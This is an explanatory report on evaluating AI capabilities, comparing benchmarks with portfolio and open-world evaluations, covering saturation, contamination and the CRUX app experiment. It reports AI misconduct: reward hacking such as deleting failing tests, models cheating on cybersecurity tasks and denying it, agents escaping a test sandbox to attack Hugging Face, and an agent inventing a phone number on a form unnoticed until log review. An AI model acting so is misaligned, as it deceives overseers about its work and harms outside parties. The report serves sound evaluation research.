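# Portfolio-style evaluation of AI capabilities compared with standardized benchmarks

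## Background: benchmarks, portfolios and what a score must do

Portfolio-style evaluation means judging what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do from a few substantial things it has made, such as a program, a research paper or a published app, and often from the record of how it made them. Most AI testing instead relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators give to every system under the same rules and score by a set procedure, usually an automatic one. Decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rest on benchmark scores, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), so it matters whether the scores mean what people think they mean.

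Grading a body of work is a much older idea than AI. In the 1990s a few American states and school districts tried it on a large scale, and researchers measured how dependable the grades were. Their findings are a basis for judging the newer AI evaluations.

### One ability, two tests

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for the ability to write software, consists of 500 problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test, describes the procedure in its guide *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives a project's code and a description of one problem, searches the files and changes the code. A computer then runs unit tests, which are small automatic checks that the code behaves as it should, and the fix passes or fails. The model's score is the percentage of problems it fixes, and no one needs to read its code to grade it.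 Before the benchmark came out, 93 software developers vetted the problems, three to each one, to check that the descriptions were clear and the tests fair.

In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 copies of the company's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a machine can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the project, which took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long, could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of the checks in most of the standard test suites for compilers. Carlini also reported that it relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and that the programs it produced ran less efficiently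 than those GCC produced with all optimizations switched off.

Anthropic released the whole project, including the history of every change. Lattner (2026), an outside compiler expert who built the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner called it "a competent textbook implementation" and found nothing new in it. Lattner also wrote that several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and concluded that the compiler would work poorly on programs outside its test suite.

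The 99% and Lattner's reading concern the same program, but the percentage could not have exposed the weakness because the agents had been working toward those very tests. Lattner's verdict, however, is one engineer's opinion of one program. Another engineer might have been more or less impressed, and nobody can compare the verdict numerically with one on another model's compiler to find out which model is better. Benchmark scores make that comparison easy, but benchmarks have their own problems. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its backing for a test it had published in 2024, saying the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its contents had leaked into models' training data.

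Carlini's compiler is an artifact, a finished piece of work that people can inspect afterwards. Carlini, who gave earlier Claude models the same job, calls the project a benchmark, but it lacks the fixed scoring rule that the word usually implies. Both tests examined a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent, working through many steps without a person directing each one. Epoch AI's scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and gets a reminder of how much text it may still read and write. Carlini's scaffold restarted each copy of Claude whenever it finished a task, and had the copies claim jobs by writing "lock" files so that two of them would not fix the same bug.

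### What makes a score trustworthy

When an artifact has to be judged, its score depends partly on the judge. A rater is a person or model that scores a piece of work, such as a teacher marking an essay. A rubric is the written criteria and score levels that raters apply; a writing rubric might describe what earns one point for organization and what earns four. Benchmarks can use both. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the handbook of a firm that ranks AI models, includes a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0 in which a language model applies a rubric alongside automatic checks, and code that fails any essential check scores zero. The number and size of the pieces of work, and whether every system is given the same tasks, are therefore better ways to tell a portfolio from a benchmark than whether humans do the grading.

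Rater reliability is how similarly different raters rank the same work. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two teachers mark the same thirty essays and put them in nearly the same order, rater reliability is high, even if one teacher is consistently harsher. In *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform*, a review of the American school programs, Stecher points out that at a correlation of 0.50, one set of scores predicts only 25 percent (0.50 squared) of the variance in the other.

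Score reliability is a stricter standard than rater agreement, since it concerns how closely a score would stay the same with different tasks as well as different raters. A student might write a fine solution to a probability problem and a muddled one to a geometry problem. Two teachers may agree about both pieces, but the student's grade will still depend on which piece went into the portfolio. Likewise, a model that builds a decent compiler may build a poor web browser.

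Validity is how well the evidence supports the interpretation that people place on a score. Stecher describes the usual way to check it, which is to compare the score with other measures. Scores on a new mathematics test should correlate more strongly with scores on other mathematics tests than with scores on a social studies test. If they do not, nobody can be sure what the new test measures. Low reliability limits validity, because a score that would change with the next rater or task cannot track an ability well. High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. SWE-bench Verified is graded by unit tests, which return nearly the same result every time, but OpenAI still stopped using it as a measure of coding ability.

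Finally, comparability is whether equal scores mean equal ability when tasks, conditions or raters differ. In February 2026, for example, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, its test environment and its limits on how much text a model could use, and models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly even though the problems were the same. Epoch AI had to retest the key models, and its main chart now leaves out the earlier results.

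### From the artist's folder to the state assessment

Artists' portfolios inspired portfolio assessment. Stecher describes an artist's portfolio as a personal collection that may include finished pictures, rough sketches and several versions of one piece, so that a viewer can see both the artist's skill and the choices behind the collection. Schools adapted the idea in different ways. A folder of drafts and revisions from across the year shows growth, one with a piece of each type shows breadth, and one of best work shows what a student can do on a good day, which may be better than the student's average work.

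Stecher reviewed five portfolio programs, in Vermont, Kentucky, Pittsburgh and California and in trials by the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal testing program. The programs had much in common. Students produced work in ordinary lessons instead of picking answers from a list, as on a conventional test. Each portfolio built up over months and contained only about three to seven pieces. Students chose the pieces, with varying help from their teachers, and usually wrote an essay or letter explaining their choices. Raters then scored the collection by a more or less objective procedure. Because teachers set different assignments and students made different choices, no two portfolios held quite the same tasks. The programs that researchers studied most closely were also meant both to change how teachers taught and to produce scores by which the public could hold schools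 to account.

Vermont, which went first, had no regular statewide testing until the late 1980s. Its education department began planning some in 1988. *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994), part of a long evaluation by the research organization RAND, reports that a high priority for the planners was to avoid the distortions of teaching that test-based accountability seemed to have caused in other states. When a school's standing depends on a test, teachers have a strong incentive to drill what the test covers and neglect the rest. The planners also wanted to encourage good teaching, protect Vermont's tradition of local control, hold all students to a high common standard and make opportunity more equal. They knew that these aims conflicted. In August 1988 Daniel Koretz, who later led the RAND evaluation, had told the education commissioner and the governor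 that a system that gives rich information about students and good incentives to teachers may look very different from one that gives highly comparable information about schools. Vermont compromised by seeking reasonable comparability among schools without stifling local invention.

After a pilot in 138 schools, the program went statewide in 1991–92 for mathematics and writing in the fourth and eighth grades. A separate committee of teachers designed the portfolio for each subject, and the designs differed. In mathematics, according to *The Promise of Portfolios* (1993), published by the educators' association ASCD, students gathered 10 to 20 items over the year and then picked five to seven "best pieces" with their teacher. Raters scored each piece on seven criteria, each with a four-point scale: four for problem solving (understanding the task, the procedures used, the decisions along the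 way and the outcome) and three for communication (mathematical language, representations such as graphs, and presentation). A single portfolio could require up to 49 judgments.

A fourth-grader's writing portfolio held a best piece; a letter explaining why it was the best; a poem, story or personal narrative; a response to a book or event; and a prose piece from another school subject. Eighth-graders included three prose pieces from other subjects. Raters gave one set of scores to the best piece and another to the rest of the portfolio as a whole. Both sets covered purpose, organization, details, voice or tone, and usage and grammar, also on four-point scales. In both subjects, the state drew a sample of portfolios from each class and had volunteer teachers score them at a central location.

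Alongside their portfolios, students took a common exam called the Uniform Test. The mathematics test mixed multiple-choice and open questions, and the writing test gave every student the same prompt. Stecher explains that the exam's main purpose at first was to check the portfolio scores against a more standardized measure. This was sensible, because agreement among raters in the first year was so low that Vermont could publish portfolio results only for the state as a whole.

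Kentucky attached heavier consequences to its assessment results. Its legislature rebuilt the state's school system in 1990 under a court order, and the new assessment covered seven subjects with multiple-choice questions, longer written answers, practical exercises and portfolios. The writing portfolio contained six pieces, among them a personal narrative, a persuasive or informative piece and a letter about the student's growth as a writer. Classroom teachers gave each portfolio one of four grades, from Novice to Distinguished, and that grade was the state's only measure of writing. Results counted toward a score for each school, which the state compared with the school's record from the previous two years. Schools that made large gains received cash rewards. Those that did poorly and failed to improve got an outside "Distinguished Educator" to work with them. Teachers were therefore grading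 portfolios that could help or hurt their own schools.

### The same hope, and where students differ from models

Advocates of open-ended AI evaluation now have much the same hopes as Vermont's planners had. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for, so a system can excel at the test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. They propose adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent gets a long, realistic task and people closely study how it went. Unlike Vermont's planners, they concede early on that such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. They still expect to avoid some of the distortion, but Lattner's reading of the compiler is a reason for caution. Building the compiler was a large task with a real product, but the agents had test suites to aim at, and their design choices seem to have followed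 the tests.

The school results do not transfer to AI whole, however. Students are many and differ widely. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are few and close together, and this changes the arithmetic of reliability. In the standard theory of testing, a reliability coefficient is a ratio:

reliability = variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + variance of error)

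Suppose students' real abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5. Reliability is then 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.80. If the same test, with the same errors, is given to models whose real abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 25), or about 0.14, even though the raters are just as accurate.

*The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues, 1993) reports that 92% of students got the lowest possible score from their first rater on one eighth-grade mathematics criterion. Two raters gave the same score 89% of the time, but the reliability coefficient was only 0.35 because students' scores varied so little.

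The leading AI models also have close scores. Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into a single index. In mid-November 2026, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave that model 61 points and third place, one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published a day earlier, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Two companies held the top five places in late October, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Vermont could at least report a dependable statewide average, because errors in grading individual children largely cancel out over thousands of them, but an evaluator who wants to know about one particular model can't average over thousands of models.

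Unlike a student, a model can be tested repeatedly from the same starting point. Artificial Analysis routinely runs some of its tests three or five times per model. Repetition averages out the luck of a single run, but it doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of task or an eccentric rater. Few people will repeat a project like Carlini's at a cost of $20,000 a run. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when runs are few, the same agent can vary more from one run to the next than two agents differ from each other.

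In Vermont, students chose the work for their portfolios with a teacher's help. But the developer or evaluator usually chooses which of an AI model's works the public sees, and a developer has a commercial interest in that choice.

The Vermont and Kentucky figures are best read as evidence about raters and tasks, and only loosely as forecasts for AI. It is unclear how closely people agree when they grade the same substantial piece of work, whether models grade better, and how many tasks and raters a dependable score needs. It is also unclear whether two results can be compared fairly when the tasks, the tools or the amount of help differed. Open-ended work may or may not be harder than a benchmark to game, that is, to score well on without the ability the score should show, and the results may not justify the expense. These questions matter most for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone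 cause severe harm, because an evaluator then needs to know what a few impressive artifacts prove and how much reassurance a few failures provide.

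## How standardized benchmarks saturate and get gamed

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them or shows where their ability ends. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions. One gets 480 right (96%) and the other 485 (97%). The second looks better, but these 500 questions are only a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have asked, and another 500 would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error estimates how much a score would vary:

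standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points for the first model's score and 0.8 for the second's, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference between them. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 2.3 points here. The gap between these models is one point, and confirming a gap that small would take roughly 2,600 questions.

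That calculation is a little too harsh, because it ignores that both models answered the same questions. But even in the most favorable case, where the second model got everything right that the first did and five more besides, the evidence would be weak. If the models were really equal, each of those five questions would be a coin toss, and all five would go to the same model one time in 16, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in 20.

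Grading errors make the comparison even less reliable. If the answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions, that is ten questions, twice the gap between the models. The lead might then go to the model that matched more of the key's wrong answers.

A saturated benchmark also stops giving an upper bound on ability. When models score 30%, their failures show what they can't yet do. At 97% on a 500-question test, only 15 failures are left, and some of those may be due to errors in the answer key. The test has no harder questions, so the score doesn't show whether the model is near its limit or far from it. This uncertainty matters most for dangerous abilities.

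### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set out to measure saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew many of them from 61 reports that major AI developers had published since 2022, and 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size and design. They then compared the best and fifth-best scores on each one:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

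saturation index = e^(−R²)

The saturation index is near 0 when the top five models' scores clearly differ and near 1 when the differences are within the noise. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the index accounts for the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number, rather than the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the models at 97% and 96% ranked first and fifth on the 500-question test, their index would be 0.97, which is very high. Using the full 500 would give 0.48, which is moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using full question counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence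 of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

Several popular safeguards made no reliable difference. Benchmarks that asked for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and varying the question format didn't help much. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with private test questions fared no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

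The best predictors of saturation were age and size. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was statistically significant only after the analysis accounted for other features. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes the number of questions. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

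### Ties below the ceiling

Models can become impossible to rank while their scores are still well below a benchmark's ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. This happened on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing. The scores of its top ten agents spanned 19.2 percentage points in September 2024 but only 3.6 in September 2026. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between any two of the 2026 agents, though each solved only 76% to 80% of the problems.

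The unit tests that grade the fixes are also too inaccurate for such a close ranking. Another research team had written stricter tests for the same problems, and these rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes. The rate varied from 10.8% to 23.2% between agents, so correcting for it could change their order as well as lower their scores. Neighboring agents on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and when Dong and colleagues corrected the scores, 8 of 18 neighboring pairs swapped places. About as many pairs swapped when they deleted the same share of passes at random, so the order of neighboring agents was essentially noise.

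Pass/fail grading causes a different problem, because it gives no credit for doing better than the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn higher scores. Using those scores, Dong and colleagues sorted the top ten models into three groups. When they regraded the same work only on whether it matched the median human contestant, all ten models tied, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant.

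The obvious remedy is to raise the bar. But when Dong and colleagues required models to match the contest winner, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem. A single bar can only separate models whose ability is close to it. They propose a graded score instead:

score = log(result ÷ baseline) ÷ log(expert's result ÷ baseline)

Results below the baseline score 0, and the maximum is 3. Suppose the task is to speed up a program and an expert doubles its speed. An agent that also doubles the speed scores 1, one that quadruples it scores 2, and one that makes the program eight times as fast scores 3. Pass/fail grading would give all three the same result. With graded scores, the top ten on ALE-Bench fell into three groups again.

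Models that pass the same task can differ widely in how well they do it. Dong and colleagues reran part of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. In one task, three models had to speed up a financial calculation, and all three passed every time. Claude Opus 5 typically made the calculation 10.9 times faster, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

However, graded scoring works only on tasks that have a quantity to measure. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail grading still separated the leaders, and the graded score made the ranking slightly less clear.

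### Leaked questions and look-alike training

One way benchmarks get gamed is contamination, the leak of test material into training data, which OpenAI reported for SWE-bench Verified. It can happen unintentionally because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, which can include a public benchmark's questions and answers. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its problems and solutions came from public software projects.

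Keeping the questions secret protects against this, but not against training on tasks that resemble the test. Kapoor and colleagues have mainly this kind of training in mind when they argue that whatever is precise enough to benchmark is precise enough to optimize for. A benchmark needs a precise description of each task and an automatic way to check the result. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded when it succeeds, needs the same two things. Anyone who can build a certain kind of benchmark can therefore build practice tasks of the same kind, and a model can train on them without seeing a real test question. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for training.

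Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, raised a similar difficulty in an Epoch AI podcast. If models improve on a hidden benchmark, it is hard to know whether they have become more capable in general or whether a developer happened to buy training tasks that resemble the benchmark.

Whether such training counts as gaming is debatable, since it may also teach the underlying skill, just as a student who works through algebra practice papers usually learns some algebra. Burnham argued that a model that does well on a benchmark can be expected to do well on similar tasks, unless it was trained on the test itself, but that people make mistakes when they infer more than that. For example, a model that can answer graduate-level science questions may still be unable to do a scientist's job, which involves much more. Burnham added that coding agents seem useful even for work unlike the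 published benchmarks, though perhaps because companies train them on many more tasks than the public sees.

The disagreement is about how far the trained ability carries over to other work, which Kapoor and colleagues do not measure. Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks are more saturated. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument, but Akhtar and colleagues say their data cannot establish the cause.

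Precision can also help an agent during the test itself. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski helped develop MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run as often as it likes. Adamczewski expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models had solved many of the early tasks before its release, including a program whose original version has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski thought it helped that the agents knew exactly what the program had to do and could tell how much was left.

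### Exploiting the grader

A model can also score well without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench*, a framework for measuring this behavior, gives the example of an agent that deletes the failing tests instead of fixing the bug. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because a model can learn them during reinforcement learning whenever they earn a reward.

Cheating can account for a large part of a benchmark score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked the logs of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by, for example, looking up published solutions or finding the answers in the testing system. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic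 failure. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

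Cheating rates differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports more of Gray Swan's results, with rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

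With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its margin of error ran from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models, however, is much too wide to be chance. Gray Swan designed these scenarios to catch cheating, so the rates do not measure how much of a model's score on other benchmarks comes from cheating. They suggest that the same loophole could inflate one model's score far more than another's.

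Evaluators can close many of these loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without reducing agents' success at the tasks. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a low rate of cheating on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

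A model can pass a benchmark without gaming it and still produce work that nobody would use. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, asked four experienced developers to review 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench problems. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the reviewers were maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects, who help decide what goes into the software.

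METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. At that rate, a model with a score of 60% would produce an acceptable fix for only about 30% of the problems.

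METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. A human developer whose code is rejected normally gets comments and tries again, but the agents could not. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and the maintainers came from only three projects, so the figure may not hold for newer models or other software. The result mainly shows how much the tests leave out. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they care about more than whether it passes.

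Automatic tests can also be too strict. The tests in these benchmarks often come from the original developers, who wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that such tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. So a benchmark score can be too high for some models and too low for others.

### Are benchmarks doomed?

Despite these faults, benchmarks do some things that open-ended evaluations cannot. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks let researchers in different places work independently, test their ideas on the same tasks and compare the results. Anyone who doubts a score can run the test again. In the Epoch AI discussion, Adamczewski argued that there will be demand for benchmarks however flawed they are, because people want to know quickly whether each new model is better than the others.

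Burnham did not think benchmarks are "doomed", even though some now cost millions of dollars and may be saturated within months. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written and cross-checked by experts, came out in late 2023 and lasted about two years, even though a new generation of reasoning models arrived in that time. Burnham also argued that a benchmark can be useful even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it shows that models can already do those tasks. Adamczewski expected benchmarks to become more expensive but also more valuable, because knowing what AI can do matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

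Adamczewski was less confident about what high scores mean. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected AI that could answer questions like GPQA's to have much larger economic effects than it did. Burnham replied that people had expected too much from the test. Adamczewski suspected the problem was deeper, because long, complicated real-world work may be very difficult to capture in any benchmark. If so, high scores on new benchmarks will also be followed by smaller economic effects than people expect.

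Frequent replacement also weakens the case for using benchmarks as a common yardstick. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. Only about a third of the agent benchmark results could be compared with those for the company's previous flagship model, because the benchmark, its version or the test setup had changed.

A new scoring method can sometimes serve the same purpose as a new set of harder tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often a model would get every question in a group right on all four of four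 tries, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (±1.5) | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (±1.5) | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (±1.7) | 80.5% (±6.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (±2.6) | 63.0% (±7.6) |

Under this rule, a model that is right 99% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. The five best models averaged about 97% on single tries, so they would average only about 60% on the stricter measure if their mistakes were random. They actually averaged 85.8%, because many of their errors were repeated misses on the same few questions.

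The stricter measure spreads the models' scores further apart, but it also widens the margins of error. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon becomes convincing, while its lead over GPT-6.2 Sol could still be due to chance. The measure mostly adds information about reliability, which matters to anyone who plans to leave a model unsupervised.

The results probably make models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individuals working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. Each person answered a question only once, so the study didn't measure human consistency. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with those errors than with text.

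## How an open-ended evaluation of an AI agent is run

Kapoor and colleagues sort AI evaluations into five levels, each slower and harder to automate than the one before. The simplest level consists of question sets with short answers, such as GPQA. The second tests open-ended chat, in which a model replies freely to the kind of request a user might make. The third consists of agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, such as SWE-bench. At the fourth, evaluators also read the agent's logs, the step-by-step records of what it did, to find out how it succeeded or failed. At the fifth, open-world evaluation, evaluators judge the attempt mainly by studying the result and the log.

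The same tasks can fall at different levels depending on who grades them. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long work tasks, for experts to grade by hand, which makes it resemble an open-world evaluation. But people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, which uses a language model as the grader and is more like an outcome-only benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues therefore classify an evaluation by its overall pattern on five dimensions.

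| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test |
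| Method of evaluation | One average score over many runs | Close reading of the logs |

No single row determines whether an evaluation is open-world. Carlini's compiler project ran in a sealed environment, but it counts because it was one long task that people judged by close study. Claude Plays Pokémon, a 2025 livestream in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to play a video game, also counts. The model was stuck in one part of the game for nearly 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in about 25, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

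### Before the run

An evaluator first chooses a task and states what success would show. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the compiler partly because its purpose was unclear. The compiler was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but weaker evidence that they can write software fit for everyday use.

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a project set up to run open-world evaluations regularly. In its first experiment, the researchers asked an agent to make a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because earlier tests had already shown that agents could write code, and they wanted to know whether an agent could handle the paperwork. An app developer has to prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy online, fill in compliance questionnaires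 and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers. The agent would succeed if its app appeared in the store, and the researchers would also count how often a person had to step in.

The next step is to build or choose a scaffold. The team used OpenClaw, which can operate a browser and keep working for days, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. They left most of OpenClaw's settings alone so that the result would reflect what an ordinary user could expect. They gave the agent full control of a virtual Mac, along with its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. This took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees.

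Dry runs come next. The CRUX team did two, which exposed faults in the scaffold, and stopped both before submission to avoid filling Apple's queue with test apps. Benchmark designers can do dry runs too, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that many of a benchmark's flaws appear only when a more capable model finds a shortcut. Repairing the benchmark then means retesting the older models. Designers of an open-world evaluation don't promise a fair comparison with older models, so they can fix faults as they find them.

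The evaluator also has to set a budget. Agents often get further with more money, so a failure on a small budget may show only that the budget was too small. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the cost next to the result, and they set a generous limit for the app.

Finally, the evaluation needs rules about human help. People may clear away obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots), but they should record when, why and how they did so. Human help can decide whether an agent succeeds. In March 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and resorted to reward hacking, but Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it. A report that mentioned only the success would lead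 readers to overestimate what the agent could do by itself.

The CRUX team told their agent about the evaluation, partly because capable models increasingly recognize tests anyway. They explained that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it was free to hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

### The app experiment

The agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would deal with a rejection.

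People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, such as a block on simulated clicks in certain login windows, or to a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find login details that the team had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found an access key in the expected place and carried on without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues call this a failure of memory management, since the agent clearly knew how to get access. They admit that sorting interventions in this way takes judgment, and someone else might have blamed the agent for the crash.

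A pass/fail mark would have recorded only that the agent succeeded. The logs also showed that it had invented a phone number to fill in Apple's form, using a number reserved for fiction, even though it had asked the team for help with the login details. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team noticed the invented number only when they reviewed the logs later. They suspect that their own rules may have encouraged it, because the agent knew that asking for help could count against it.

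The logs also show why the experiment cost about $991. Only $25 of that went on making and submitting the app. Almost all the rest paid for the agent to check whether Apple had made a decision every five minutes, instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, passed the checks to subagents (helper agents it could start itself) and began keeping shorter notes. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

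The app works, but its sound switch does nothing and the screenshot in its store listing has obvious formatting errors, so Apple's approval was only a rough indication of quality. A single run also can't show how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators who can afford it report success rates over repeated attempts, or per dollar spent, alongside the best result.

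The researchers told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it. Eight hours of setup might be a nuisance for an honest developer with one app, but a spammer would have to do it only once before submitting thousands.

### The shadow evaluation

Apple's approval of the app was a clear result, but no equally simple check shows whether a piece of research is good. An agent's paper could be sent to a scientific conference, where reviewers would judge it without knowing who wrote it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate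 papers cheaply, submit many and announce only the acceptances.

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference. The answer was not online, so the agent couldn't look it up, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

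The evaluation covered two papers. One was about whether "personas", stable patterns in a language model's behavior such as cheerfulness or caution, could be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. For that paper, the agent had to design an alarm that would go off when new data made the predictions materially worse, but not when the data had changed harmlessly. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

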